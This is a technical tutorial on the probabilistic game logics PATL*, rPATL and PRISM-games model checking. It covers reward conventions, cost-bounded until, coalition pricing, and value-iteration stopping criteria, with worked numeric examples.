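The state formulas are unchanged. An inner path formula now applies to the rest of the same run. X ψ is true if ψ is true of the run without its first state. ψ₁ U ψ₂ is true if ψ₂ is true of the part of the run starting at some state, and ψ₁ is true of the part starting at each earlier state. Chen and colleagues' rPATL\* has the same path formulas plus rPATL's reward operator. It omits the bounded until for simplicity, but you can still express a short deadline with X, for example by writing F≤2 φ as φ ∨ X(φ ∨ X φ).

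For example, ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩ P≥1 [G F recharge] means that players 1 and 3 have a strategy that makes the run visit a "recharge" state infinitely often with probability 1. F recharge means that a recharge happens now or later, and G requires this at every point of the run, so there is never a last recharge.

A modeller who has only PATL might write the weaker formula ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩ P≥1 [G ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩ P≥1 [F recharge]] instead. Suppose the only charger works once and then breaks, and the players can wait beside it as long as they like. The PATL formula is true because players who wait for ever are always able to recharge, but the PATL\* formula is false because nobody can recharge twice.

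Other requirements need the extra power because they combine several conditions on the same run. Chen and colleagues' formula ⟨⟨4⟩⟩ P>0.5 [(G safe) ∧ (F G success)] means that player 4 can, with probability above 0.5, make the system stay in "success" states from some point on without ever visiting an unsafe state. Two separate PATL formulas, one for safety and one for success, could each be satisfied by a different strategy. The requirement that a server answer every request also needs PATL\*, with G (request → F answer) as the goal. But many combined requirements can be written with a single until operator. For example, "reach the exit without a collision on the way" is ¬collision U exit. Staying within PATL avoids the much higher worst-case complexity of checking PATL\*.

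### Common mistakes

A writer can easily reverse a threshold or name the wrong players, and PRISM-games' documentation of its property language contains an example of each mistake. One comment describes "the maximum probability" that two players can guarantee, but the query below it uses `Pmin=?`. Another comment refers to players p1 and p2, but its query has `<<p1,p3>>`. Both queries are valid, so PRISM-games would evaluate them without a warning. In the four-state game, either mistake would change the answer for players 1 and 3 in s0 from 0.5 to 0.

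Modellers can easily make both errors at once when writing security requirements. To require a break-in risk of at most 1%, a modeller might write ⟨⟨attackers⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F breach]. This formula is true of almost any system, because the attackers can keep the risk low by doing nothing. The correct formula is ⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩ P≤0.01 [F breach]. In a turn-based game where every player is either an attacker or a defender, this is equivalent to ¬⟨⟨attackers⟩⟩ P>0.01 [F breach].

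A formula can also be true regardless of the coalition's ability. For example, players 1 and 2 "can reach t" from s3 only because they are already there. Checking the formula again with an empty coalition, which PRISM-games writes as `<<>>`, can reveal this. If the formula is still true, the coalition contributes nothing. Conditional goals can have the same problem, because G (request → F answer) is true of every run in which nobody makes a request. Checking ⟨⟨Π⟩⟩ P>0 [F request] shows whether all the players together can produce a request, and so whether the condition can ever apply. A controller can also satisfy G safe by never letting anything move, so a safety requirement usually needs a progress requirement on the same run.

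Leaving out a deadline can make a weak system look perfect. In the river example, if one company always treats its wastewater, the water eventually reaches high quality with probability 1, even if the other company always discharges. Starting from normal quality, the guaranteed probability of reaching high quality is 0.5 within one step, about 0.65 within five and about 0.81 within ten. A town that needs clean water this week therefore needs a formula with a deadline. The modeller also has to check what a step represents, because when four agents take turns, 45 steps give each of them only 11 or 12 moves.

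The threshold in a PATL formula applies to the whole run, not to each step. If a system stays safe with probability 0.9 at each step, its chance of staying safe for ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and its chance of staying safe forever is 0. It therefore fails ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [G safe]. Zhang and colleagues show that PATL cannot express the requirement that a coalition can always keep the risk of leaving the safe states in the next step below 0.1. They introduce a different logic that can express it.

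## Writing a requirement about reward or cost

PATL can express how likely agents 1 and 2 are to finish their job on time. Requirements about average completion time, energy use or spending need rPATL's reward operator R, which compares an expected total with a threshold.

### Expected reward until a target

The general form is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r}⋈x [F φ],

where r is a reward structure, x is a number, and the states that satisfy φ form the target. If a run s₀, s₁, … first enters the target at step k, its total is

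r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₖ₋₁).

The formula is true in a state if the merged coalition has a strategy that keeps the expected total within the bound against every opposing strategy. The numerical queries Rmin=? and Rmax=? work like Pmin=? and Pmax=?, so Rmin=? suits costs and Rmax=? suits gains.

In the four-state game from the previous sections, suppose visits to s0, s1, s2 and s3 cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. All three players together can get from s0 to the target s3 at an expected cost of 2.5. Player 1 chooses b, which leads to s2 half the time (cost 2) and to s1 and then s2 the other half (cost 1 + 2). If player 1 becomes an opponent, it chooses a, so every run passes through s1 and the cost rises to 3. If player 2 becomes an opponent, it can stay in s1 forever, and the cost has no limit.

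The sum stops just before the target, so the cost of 3 in s3 never counts. For the same reason, a bonus of 100 on a goal state has no effect. In models with action rewards, the modeller can put the bonus on the action that enters the goal, because the sum includes that action's reward. If a requirement doesn't name a reward structure, PRISM uses the first one in the model file, according to its *Reward-based properties*, so reordering the file can change the answer.

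Rewards can also count events. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two robots on a grid, with a reward structure that gives 1 to every state in which the second robot has crashed. The formula ⟨⟨rbt2⟩⟩ R{crash}≤1.5 [F goal2] means that the second robot can keep its expected number of crashes on the way to its goal at 1.5 or below, whatever the first robot does.

### Runs that never reach the target

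A robot may never arrive, and the sum above doesn't cover that case. Chen and colleagues define three versions of the operator, which differ only in the total they give to a run that misses the target:

- F∞ makes the total infinite;
- F0 makes it zero;
- Fc makes it whatever the run accumulates over its whole length.

The infinite convention suits completion time, because a job that never ends has no finite duration. Any chance of missing the target, however small, makes the expectation infinite, so a finite upper bound also requires the coalition to reach the target with probability 1. The robots' crash formula uses this convention, so it requires arrival as well as few crashes.

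The zero convention suits incentives that pay out only on completion. Aistis Šimaitis's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), gives the example of a company that credits a user with £1 for each new customer but pays nothing until the user has brought in 100. The third convention, Fc, suits resource use, since a device drains its battery whether or not it completes its task.

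Each convention can give misleading results if the coalition optimises in the wrong direction. Under F0, a coalition minimising a cost can achieve zero by never finishing. Under F∞, a coalition maximising a gain gets an infinite expected value if there is any chance of failure. Minimising a cost under Fc can favour an unreliable plan with a low expected cost, as in Šimaitis's model of agents forming a team. Two agents can start a job at a cost of 50, or at a cost of 5 with a 0.2 probability that it fails permanently. After a successful start, an uncooperative third agent can force them to begin again with probability 0.5.

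Under F∞ the agents have to use the reliable start. Their expected cost V satisfies V = 50 + 0.5V, so V = 100. Under Fc they use the cheap start, and V = 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × V, so V = 25/3, or about 8.33. However, this plan completes the job with probability only 2/3 against the same opponent.

If play reaches the target with probability 1 whatever the players do, all three conventions give the same answer. This held in the household energy study, where the target was the end of the third day. A modeller can check this with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ P≥1 [F target], which treats every player as an opponent. Otherwise, the modeller has to choose the convention that matches the requirement. F∞ is the default in PRISM and the only version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues kept for concurrent games. They considered the other two easy to add for adversarial formulas, but in 2020 no algorithm could handle them in equilibrium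 formulas.

### One game with three answers

The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper contains a game with one agent and three states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each visit to the starting state, s0. There it can stop, which takes it to the target, s1, or continue, which takes it back to s0 with probability 0.9 and to a dead end, s2, with probability 0.1. The agent earns nothing in s1 or s2 and can't leave either.

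Under the infinite convention, the agent can make its expected reward infinite by continuing just once, because it then has a 0.1 chance of landing in the dead end.

Under Fc, the agent keeps what it has earned even in the dead end, so it should never stop, even though it is then certain to miss the target. The value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10.

Under the zero convention, the agent loses everything if it hits the dead end. If it plans to stop on its nth visit to s0, it gets that far with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ and then collects n, so the plan is worth n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. This is 1 for n = 1, about 3.28 for n = 5, and about 3.43 for n = 15. The maximum is 9 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 3.87, reached by continuing eight times and stopping on the ninth visit. Stopping on the tenth visit is worth exactly the same. Once the agent has earned n, stopping yields n, while playing one more round and then stopping yields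 0.9(n + 1) on average, which is higher only when n is below 9.

This plan requires the agent to remember how much it has earned. A memoryless strategy can only stop with some fixed probability x on every visit, and its expected reward is

Σ n · x · (0.9(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹ = x / (0.1 + 0.9x)², summing over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The best choice is x = 1/9, which gives 25/9, or about 2.78. Counting visits therefore improves the result by 39%. Chen and colleagues prove that in general the coalition needs to remember only the total so far, and only up to some finite bound. Beyond that bound, it would lose so much by missing the target that it should maximise the probability of reaching it. Under the other two conventions, an optimal strategy needs no memory, which makes these formulas easier to check.

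If the same numbers are costs, the agent minimises them and the answers change again:

| Convention | Highest expected total | Lowest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (F∞) | infinite | 1 |
| Zero (F0) | about 3.87 | 0 |
| Accumulated (Fc) | 10 | 1 |

The lowest total under F0 is 0 because the agent can continue until it hits the dead end, which wipes out its costs.

The best plan under F0 reaches the target with probability only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, even though a designer might choose F0 to discourage unfinished runs. The agent accepts a 57% risk of failure because the reward for success keeps growing. If completion matters in itself, the designer has to add a probability requirement that the same strategy must satisfy.

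### Rewards over a fixed number of steps

Some systems have no natural target. For these, Kwiatkowska and colleagues added two operators to rPATL:

- I=k is the reward of the state reached after exactly k steps;
- C≤k is the reward accumulated over the first k steps, from s₀ to sₖ₋₁, including action rewards.

Neither I=k nor C≤k needs a convention for paths that never reach a target. PRISM's manual illustrates both with a disk controller that keeps a queue of requests. If each state's reward is the current length of the queue, I=100 gives the expected length at time 100. If each lost request adds a reward of 1, C≤k gives the expected number of requests lost in the first k steps.

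If only states carry rewards and every player's strategy is fixed, the value of C≤k is the sum of the values of I=0 through I=k−1. The optimised values don't add up this way. Suppose an agent can send only one message, and the state right after sending has a reward of 1. The agent can earn that reward at step 3 or at step 7, so Rmax=? returns 1 for both I=3 and I=7, but the agent's highest total over ten steps is 1.

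If the requirement is only on I=100, the controller can also let the queue grow for most of the time and clear it just before step 100. C≤k is safer when performance matters throughout. The two operators are mixed up in one place in the PRISM-games documentation, where a comment describes the reward at step k but the query below it uses `C<=k`.

The tool also accepts `C` without a bound, for the total over the whole run. This form requires a *stopping game*, in which play will, with probability 1, reach a zero-reward state and stay there, whatever strategies the players use. The three-state game is a stopping game, and its highest total is again 10.

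### Limiting the chance of overspending

A plan can meet a limit on expected cost even though some of its runs far exceed that limit. Suppose one plan costs 50 with probability 0.9 and 500 with probability 0.1. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 95, so it meets a limit of 100. Another plan always costs 100. A query for the minimum expected cost selects the first plan, although one run in ten costs five times the limit.

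The expected cost does limit the probability of high costs a little. If costs are never negative and their mean is m, the probability of spending b or more is at most m/b. A mean of 95 therefore implies that the probability of spending 500 or more is at most 0.19, which is nearly twice the true probability.

Chen and colleagues therefore also define a reward-bounded until operator, φ₁ U{r}≤x φ₂. A run satisfies it if it reaches a φ₂ state after passing only through φ₁ states, and has accumulated no more than x by then. The operator goes inside P, as in their example

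⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P>0.9 [true U{r}≤100 success].

The plan that always costs 100 satisfies this formula, provided it always succeeds. The cheaper plan narrowly fails, because it stays within 100 with probability exactly 0.9. Runs that overspend and runs that never succeed must together have probability below 0.1.

To check such a formula, the model checker needs to know how much the run has already spent. Suppose an agent can make a cheap attempt at a job, which costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.5, or a reliable one, which costs 30 and succeeds with probability 0.9. After a failure it can try again. Let f(b) be the highest probability of success with b left to spend. Then

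f(b) = max(0.5 + 0.5 f(b − 10), 0.9 + 0.1 f(b − 30)),

where the agent can choose only attempts it can afford, and f(0) = 0. The first values are:

| Budget left | Cheap attempt first | Reliable attempt first | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a budget of 40, the agent can make a cheap attempt first and, if it fails, a reliable one. No strategy that ignores the remaining budget does as well. Four cheap attempts in a row succeed with probability 0.9375, and an agent that only makes reliable attempts has budget for only one. Always making cheap attempts has the lowest expected cost, at 10/0.5 = 20 compared with about 33 for reliable attempts, but it is not the strategy most likely to succeed within budget. In a game with opponents, the same recursion takes the minimum instead of the maximum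 in the opponents' states.

Tracking the budget makes the model larger. If the rewards are whole numbers and the bound is 100, each original state can have up to 101 versions. Fractional rewards have to be scaled to whole numbers first. The energy costs in the sensor network are multiples of 0.1 millijoules, so a bound of 75 millijoules gives 751 possible amounts. The model with five sensors could grow from about 100,000 states to about 75 million.

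The examples in PRISM-games' property documentation don't include this operator. A modeller can get the same result by adding a variable `spent` to the model, increasing it with each cost, and capping it at 101 to mean "over budget". An ordinary query then suffices:

```
<<1>> Pmax=? [ F ("success" & spent<=100) ]
```

The original paper's definition of the operator includes the reward of the final φ₂ state, but its recursive algorithm does not. The two agree if that state has zero reward. Even with P≥1, this operator allows runs that overspend, provided their total probability is zero. Some other logics impose a hard budget that no run may exceed.

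### Finding a coalition within a budget

So far, the writer of the formula has chosen the coalition. A designer may instead want to know whether any affordable coalition can do the job, for example when deciding which sensors to protect from tampering. Chen and colleagues give each player i a price p(i) and add the formula

⟨⟨?⟩⟩≤y P⋈q [ψ],

which is true if some coalition with a total price of at most y can meet the probability bound. A version with R works the same way. If every player has a price of 1, the formula limits the size of the coalition. These prices are separate from the rewards and costs that build up during a run.

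In the four-state game, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 have prices 1, 3 and 2. Starting from s0:

- ⟨⟨?⟩⟩≤3 P≥0.5 [F t] is true, because players 1 and 3 cost 3 and can guarantee 0.5;
- ⟨⟨?⟩⟩≤4 P≥1 [F t] is false, because only coalitions containing both players 2 and 3 can guarantee 1, and these cost at least 5;
- ⟨⟨?⟩⟩≤5 P≥1 [F t] is true.

A higher price doesn't always buy more influence. Players 1 and 2 cost 4 together and can't guarantee any positive probability of reaching t.

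The difficulty is the number of possible coalitions, which is 2ⁿ for n players, or more than a billion for 30. For a fixed coalition, either answer has a short proof, which is a strategy for the coalition if it can meet the bound and a strategy for the opponents if it can't. (The zero convention is an exception, because its strategies may need exponentially large memories.) With prices, a coalition and its strategy are still a short proof of "yes", but a proof of "no" has to rule out every affordable coalition, each of which may need a different opposing strategy.

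Checking goes from being in NP ∩ coNP to being NP-hard. Chen and colleagues take the hardness from an earlier result for ATL, so it doesn't depend on probabilities. They also show that, without F0, a polynomial-time algorithm that can call a solver for NP problems could solve the problem.

The search is often smaller in practice. Adding a member never weakens a coalition, so an analyst can skip any coalition that could add another player and stay within the budget. If the players are interchangeable, only the coalition's size matters. Chen and colleagues used this in their sensor study by checking coalitions {1}, {1,2} and so on.

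They found that larger coalitions were better at recovering from a state where every sensor preferred the worst target, when recovery meant being able to agree on the best target within ten steps with probability above 0.9. But when they defined recovery by a limit on the coalition's expected energy use, a single sensor did better than any larger coalition. This may be partly because the reward structure counts only the energy used by coalition members, so a larger coalition has to share the same limit among more sensors. They wrote the limit with Fc, so a coalition that could sleep indefinitely without using energy would meet it without ever agreeing on a target.

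### Discounted, average and ratio rewards

For a system that runs indefinitely, the total reward is often infinite under every reasonable strategy. Discounting keeps it finite by multiplying the reward at step i by dⁱ, where d is a number between 0 and 1:

r(s₀) + d·r(s₁) + d²·r(s₂) + …

With a discount factor of d = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. A reward of 20 that arrives after ten steps is worth 20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 6.97, so an agent would rather have 7 immediately.

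The long-run average is the reward per step over the first n steps, as n grows without limit. It gives the same weight to every step, so what happens in any finite opening period makes no difference. For example, suppose plan A earns 5 per step from the start, and plan B earns nothing for 100 steps and then 6 per step for ever:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 200 steps | 1,000 | 600 |
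| Total over 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Discounted total, d = 0.9 | 50 | about 0.002 |
| Discounted total, d = 0.999 | 5,000 | about 5,429 |
| Long-run average | 5 | 6 |

Plan B would have the higher average even if its opening period lasted a million steps. The average is therefore a poor measure for a system that its owners will replace after a year.

A ratio reward divides the long-run average of one reward structure by that of another, for example messages by energy. Suppose one radio setting sends 2 messages per step using 4 millijoules, and another sends 1 message per step using 1 millijoule. The first sends more messages per step, but the second is more efficient, with a ratio of 1 message per millijoule compared with 0.5. The ratio ignores volume, so a device that sends one message a year could have an excellent ratio. A ratio requirement therefore usually needs a minimum rate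 as well.

Chen and colleagues left discounted and average rewards out of rPATL because they considered discounting less useful for the systems they had in mind and averages hard to implement for stochastic games. They mention that a modeller can still express discounting by changing the game. The usual construction lets the game continue with probability d after each step and otherwise moves it to a permanent state with no reward. The game is still running at step i with probability dⁱ, so the expected total equals the discounted one. In the three-state game, the dead end has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The construction works with Fc but not with F∞, because F∞ assigns infinite reward to plays that end early.

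Models without competing players no longer need this construction, because version 4.11 of PRISM, the tool that PRISM-games extends, introduced discounted rewards in October 2026. A query such as `Rmax=? [ C{discount=0.9} ]` works for purely random processes and Markov decision processes. For games, discounting still requires changing the model or using a different logic, such as a strategy logic with discounting.

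PRISM-games supports long-run averages and ratios, but only for turn-based games:

```
<<1>> R{"r"}>=2.5 [ S ]
<<1>> R{"r"}/{"c"}>=0.5 [ S ]
```

Here `S` stands for the long run. These queries require the game to be *controllable multichain*. According to PRISM-games' overview article, this means that one side can steer play from any state, with probability 1, into any region that the game never leaves once it enters.

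Both queries concern expectations, so they can hide bad runs too. Suppose a random event at the start determines whether a machine earns 1 or 3 per step forever, with equal probability. The expected average is 2, which meets a threshold of 1.5, but half of all runs average only 1. PRISM-games has a stricter form, `<<1>> P>=1 [ R(path){"r"}>=1.5 [ S ] ]`, which the machine fails because it requires the average of the run itself to reach 1.5 with probability 1. *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche) gives an algorithm for combining several such conditions. The algorithm produces strategies as close to optimal as the user chooses and doesn't require the game to be controllable multichain.

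## Computing the answer when agents take turns

Checking an rPATL formula in a turn-based game mainly requires computing the best probability or expected reward that the coalition can guarantee from each state. Chen and colleagues compute these values by repeatedly updating rough estimates. The method is easy to program and can handle millions of states, but the usual rule for stopping it can give badly wrong answers.

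### Working from the inside out

The model-checking procedure takes a formula and returns the set of states in which it is true. It starts with the smallest subformulas:

1. For an atomic proposition, look up the states that carry the label. For "not" and "and", take the complement or the intersection of sets already found.
2. For a formula that starts with a coalition operator, form the coalition game.
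3. Compute the value of every state in that game.
4. Compare each value with the threshold and keep the states that pass.
5. Treat the resulting set as a new label, and go on to the next larger subformula.

To check ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥1 [F ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ P≥1 [F t]] in the four-state game from the earlier sections, the model checker starts with the inner formula. For player 3 alone, the values of reaching t are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the inner formula is true in s2 and s3. The model checker gives both states a new label w, merges players 1 and 2 to form a second coalition game, and evaluates ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥1 [F w]. Every state has the value 1, so the whole formula is true everywhere. The model checker solves one game for each coalition operator, however deeply the operators are nested.

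The coalition maximises and its opponents minimise when the formula's bound uses ≥ or >, and they swap roles when it uses ≤ or <. Because turn-based games are determined, a program needs a routine for only one of these cases and can handle the other by switching to the opposing coalition.

### Value iteration

Let V(s) be the value of state s, and let opt stand for max if the coalition owns s and for min if an opponent does. For "next", one step of arithmetic gives the answer:

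V(s) = opt over a of Σ Δ(s, a)(s′), summing over the states s′ that satisfy φ.

For the bounded until φ₁ U≤k φ₂, the value Vₖ(s) depends on the number of steps left:

- Vₖ(s) = 1 if φ₂ is true in s;
- Vₖ(s) = 0 if φ₁ and φ₂ are both false in s;
- V₀(s) = 0 if only φ₁ is true in s;
- otherwise, Vₖ(s) = opt over a of Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), summing over all states s′.

The value of the unbounded until is the limit of Vₖ(s) as k grows. Value iteration approximates it by applying the last equation repeatedly.

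A small game shows the method at work. In s0 the coalition can gamble, which reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in failure, or it can move to s1. In s1 the opponent has two options. One reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends in failure. The other reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to s0. Each round uses the values from the round before:

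| Round | s0 (coalition) | s1 (opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | max(0.6, 0) = 0.6 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5 |
| 2 | max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7 |
| 3 | max(0.6, 0.7) = 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7 |
| 4 | max(0.6, 0.7) = 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.7 |

Both values settle at 0.7 after three rounds. So ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.7 [F goal] is true in s0, and the same formula with P>0.7 is false. The value of s0 doesn't change between rounds 1 and 2 even though it is still too low, so any stopping test has to check all the states.

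The rows also give the answers to the bounded queries. With a deadline of two steps, the coalition can guarantee only 0.6 from s0 and should gamble at once, but with three or more steps it should move to s1.

### From values to strategies

For an unbounded until, both sides have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, so each strategy can be written as a list with one action per state. Šimaitis's thesis describes how PRISM-games builds this list from the results of value iteration. In the small game, the coalition moves to s1 and the opponent takes the option worth 0.7. For a bounded until, the list needs an entry for each combination of state and number of steps left.

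Picking any action that attains the maximum isn't always safe. Suppose players 2 and 3 form the coalition in the four-state game. From s1, player 2 can stay or go to s2. Both states have the value 1, so both actions attain the maximum, but a player who always stays never reaches t. One safeguard is to record a new action only when it strictly raises the state's estimate. In round 1 the estimate for s2 rises to 1, and in round 2 the move to s2 raises the estimate for s1 to 1. Staying never raises it, so the move remains the recorded action for s1.

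The opponents don't have this problem, because a run that never reaches t suits them. With rewards under the infinite convention F∞, the side that minimises the cost has the problem instead, and must choose, among its optimal actions, ones that make the run reach the target with probability 1.

### Three algorithms for expected reward

For all three reward conventions, the model checker first turns every target state into a dead end with zero reward. For Fc and F∞, it then solves

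f(s) = r(s) + opt over a of Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · f(s′),

with f(s) = 0 in the target. The two conventions differ in which states have an infinite value and in which solution is the right one when the equations have several.

Under Fc, which keeps whatever reward a run accumulates, a state has an infinite value if the maximising side can, with positive probability, make the run visit rewarding states infinitely often. The model checker finds these states by a separate analysis and removes them, because their estimates would otherwise rise forever. For the remaining states, it starts from 0 and iterates up to the smallest solution, or *least fixpoint*. Starting from 0 ensures that the total includes only reward that some run collects.

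Under F∞, a state has an infinite value if the maximising side can keep the probability of reaching the target below 1. After removing these states, the model checker needs the *greatest* fixpoint, because cycles with zero reward can give the equations more than one solution. Suppose a robot that minimises its total reward can wait in a depot with reward 0, or leave through a gate with reward 5 and reach the target. The equation for the depot is f = min(f, 5), and every number from 0 to 5 solves it. The right answer is 5, because waiting forever misses the target and so has an infinite value under F∞. Value iteration from 0 would stay at 0, which is the right answer under Fc.

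Chen and colleagues therefore approach the solution from above. They replace every zero reward outside the target with a small positive number ε and compute the least fixpoint of the altered game, which is at least as high as the true value. With ε = 1, the estimate for the depot rises 1, 2, 3 and so on to 6. They then restore the original rewards and continue from that estimate, and the next update gives min(6, 5) = 5. Any positive ε works, but with ε = 0.001, reaching the fixpoint of the altered game in this example would take about 5,000 rounds. The calculation also has to exclude infinity as a solution. A state that has a reward of 1 per visit and leads to the target half the time has the equation f = 1 + 0.5f, which is satisfied by both the correct value, 2, and infinity.

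Under the zero convention F0, the coalition has to remember the reward collected so far, up to a bound B, and should then simply maximise its chance of reaching the target. The algorithm first removes the states with infinite value, where the coalition can go on collecting reward while keeping the target within reach. It then computes B. For each state where the coalition has a move that lowers its chance of reaching the target, let p be the highest probability of reaching the target that it can guarantee, and let p′ be the highest if its next move has to be such a move. B is the largest value of

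(expected reward under Fc) / (p − p′).

In the three-state game of the previous section, an agent earns 1 per visit to s0 and then either stops at the target or continues with a 0.1 risk of a dead end. The Fc value is 10, p is 1 and p′ is 0.9, so B = 10/0.1 = 100. An agent that arrives in s0 with 100 should stop and finish with 101. The algorithm works down from there, one possible total at a time:

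| Reward before this visit | Stop | Continue | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 | 7.29 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0 | 1 | about 3.87 | about 3.87 |

The model checker calculates a separate value for each state and each total below B. Because B is far above the point where the agent should stop, many of these calculations are unnecessary.

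### Knowing when to stop

The estimates for the small game stopped changing after three rounds, but in many games they only approach the true values. For players 2 and 3 in the four-state game, for example, the estimate for s0 gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. A program that relied on iteration alone would report that P≥1 is false. Tools therefore first search the game's graph for states whose value is exactly 0 or 1.

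For the other states, Chen and colleagues stop when no estimate has changed by as much as a tolerance ε since the last round. In their experiments, each further division of ε by ten added a roughly constant number of rounds, so a strict tolerance was affordable. But a small change doesn't imply a small error. Suppose each step reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the state as it was. The value is 1, and the estimate after k rounds is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. With a tolerance of 0.001:

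- round 1 raises the estimate from 0 to 0.001, a change that is not below the tolerance;
- round 2 raises it by 0.000999 to 0.001999, and the iteration stops.

The reported probability is about 0.002. In this example the remaining error is always 999 times the last change, so even a tolerance of one in a million leaves an error of about 0.001. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate helps a little. With a relative tolerance of 0.001, the iteration stops near 0.5.

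The graph search would catch this case, because the value is exactly 1. It doesn't help when each step reaches the goal with probability 0.0005 and fails permanently with the same probability. The value is then 0.5, but the absolute test stops after one round with an estimate of 0.0005.

These errors make a probability too low, which is dangerous when the coalition wants to prevent the event, though harmless when it wants the event to happen. Suppose an attacker has a one in a thousand chance of breaking in at each step and can keep trying. A break-in is certain in the long run, but a model checker could report a risk of 0.002 and accept the requirement P≤0.01 [F breach].

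### Bounds from both sides

*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first practical stopping rule with a guarantee for turn-based games. Previously, value iteration guaranteed its result only after a number of rounds exponential in the number of states, which was infeasible even for small games. The paper's method, *bounded value iteration*, adds a sequence of upper bounds that start at 1 everywhere except in failure states, and lowers them using the same equations. The algorithm stops when the upper and lower bounds for the initial state are less than ε apart, so the error is less than ε.

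In the game with values of 0.7, the upper bounds for s0 and s1 are 1 and 0.7 after one round, and both are 0.7 after two. The lower bounds also reach 0.7 in round 3, so the values must be exactly 0.7. In the slow example, the upper bound is 1 from the start, and reaching a precision of 0.001 takes 6,905 rounds instead of two.

The upper bounds can get stuck in *end components*, which are sets of states where play could stay forever. When players 1 and 3 form the coalition in the four-state game, player 2 can stay in s1, so the value of s1 is 0. But each update sets the upper bound for s1 to the minimum of its old value and the upper bound for s2, and since both are 1, it never falls.

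With only one player, the remedy is to merge each end component into a single state, since all its states have the same value. In a game, states in the same end component can have different values. Suppose the opponent can move from state p to q or r, where the coalition chooses whether to return to p or leave. Leaving reaches the goal with probability 0.4 from q and 0.8 from r. The opponent will always choose q, so p and q are worth 0.4 and r is worth 0.8. Merging all three would give p a value of 0.8.

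Kelmendi and colleagues leave the game as it is and lower the upper bounds, which they call *deflating*. After each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Use the lower bounds to find the opponent's moves that look worse for it than its best move, and ignore them.
2. Find the largest sets of states in which play could still circulate for ever.
3. In each set, reduce every upper bound to at most the best value that the coalition could get by leaving.

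In the example, the lower bounds for p, q and r after two rounds are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The algorithm ignores the move from p to r, finds the set {p, q}, and reduces both upper bounds to 0.4. In the next round, the upper bound for r drops to 0.8. In the four-state game, the coalition cannot leave s1, so the upper bound for s1 drops to 0. The algorithm recomputes these sets each round because early lower bounds can be misleading.

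The guarantee often adds little running time. On an energy-management model with 62,245 states, bounded value iteration and ordinary PRISM-games both took 8 seconds for one property and 4 for another. On a cloud-computing model with 34,954 states, about half of which formed end components that needed deflating, bounded value iteration took 59 seconds and PRISM-games took 6. A variant that simulates runs and updates only the states they visit took 4 seconds on the cloud model and explored 570 states, but it took 17 and 29 seconds for the two properties of the energy model.

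Two-sided bounds still converge slowly when a run can repeat the same random step many times. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2024) adapts a method that treats the repetition as a geometric series. Suppose that after k steps a run has reached the goal with probability g and is still undecided with probability u. If the pattern repeats, the total probability of success is g + ug + u²g + …, or g/(1 − u). With several undecided states, the highest and lowest of these ratios give upper and lower estimates of the probability of success after the first k steps. For a state that succeeds with probability 0.01, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats, one step gives the exact value, 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, while bounded value iteration needs 682 rounds to get within a millionth of it.

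The method already existed for models without end components. Azeem and colleagues extended it to games, whether or not they have end components. They present it as a way to improve bounded value iteration in the future rather than as a faster tool.

*Strategy iteration* avoids the stopping problem in another way. It fixes a strategy for one side, computes the other side's best reply, and switches any action that can be improved. If the coalition in the small game begins by gambling, s0 is worth 0.6 and s1 is worth 0.7. The coalition therefore switches to s1, after which no change improves on 0.7. Each pass requires solving a one-player problem, which often makes the method slow. In 2020, *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* listed value iteration as the only method in PRISM-games. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov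 Decision Processes*, implemented both value iteration and strategy iteration for models in which an adversary chooses each probability from an interval. Their strategy iteration is exact and needs only slightly more computation than their value iteration, which is slightly imprecise.

### Run times and tools

Checking time depends on more than the number of states, as run times published by Chen and colleagues in 2013 show. On a 2.8 GHz PC with 32 GB of memory, a team-formation model with 907,993 states took 11.2 seconds to check. A model of an investor in a futures market took 121.8 seconds with only 750,893 states, and nearly 14 minutes with 2.9 million. The team-formation game has no cycles, so its values become exact after a limited number of rounds. The comparison is rough because the investor query concerned an expected reward, while the team-formation query concerned a probability.

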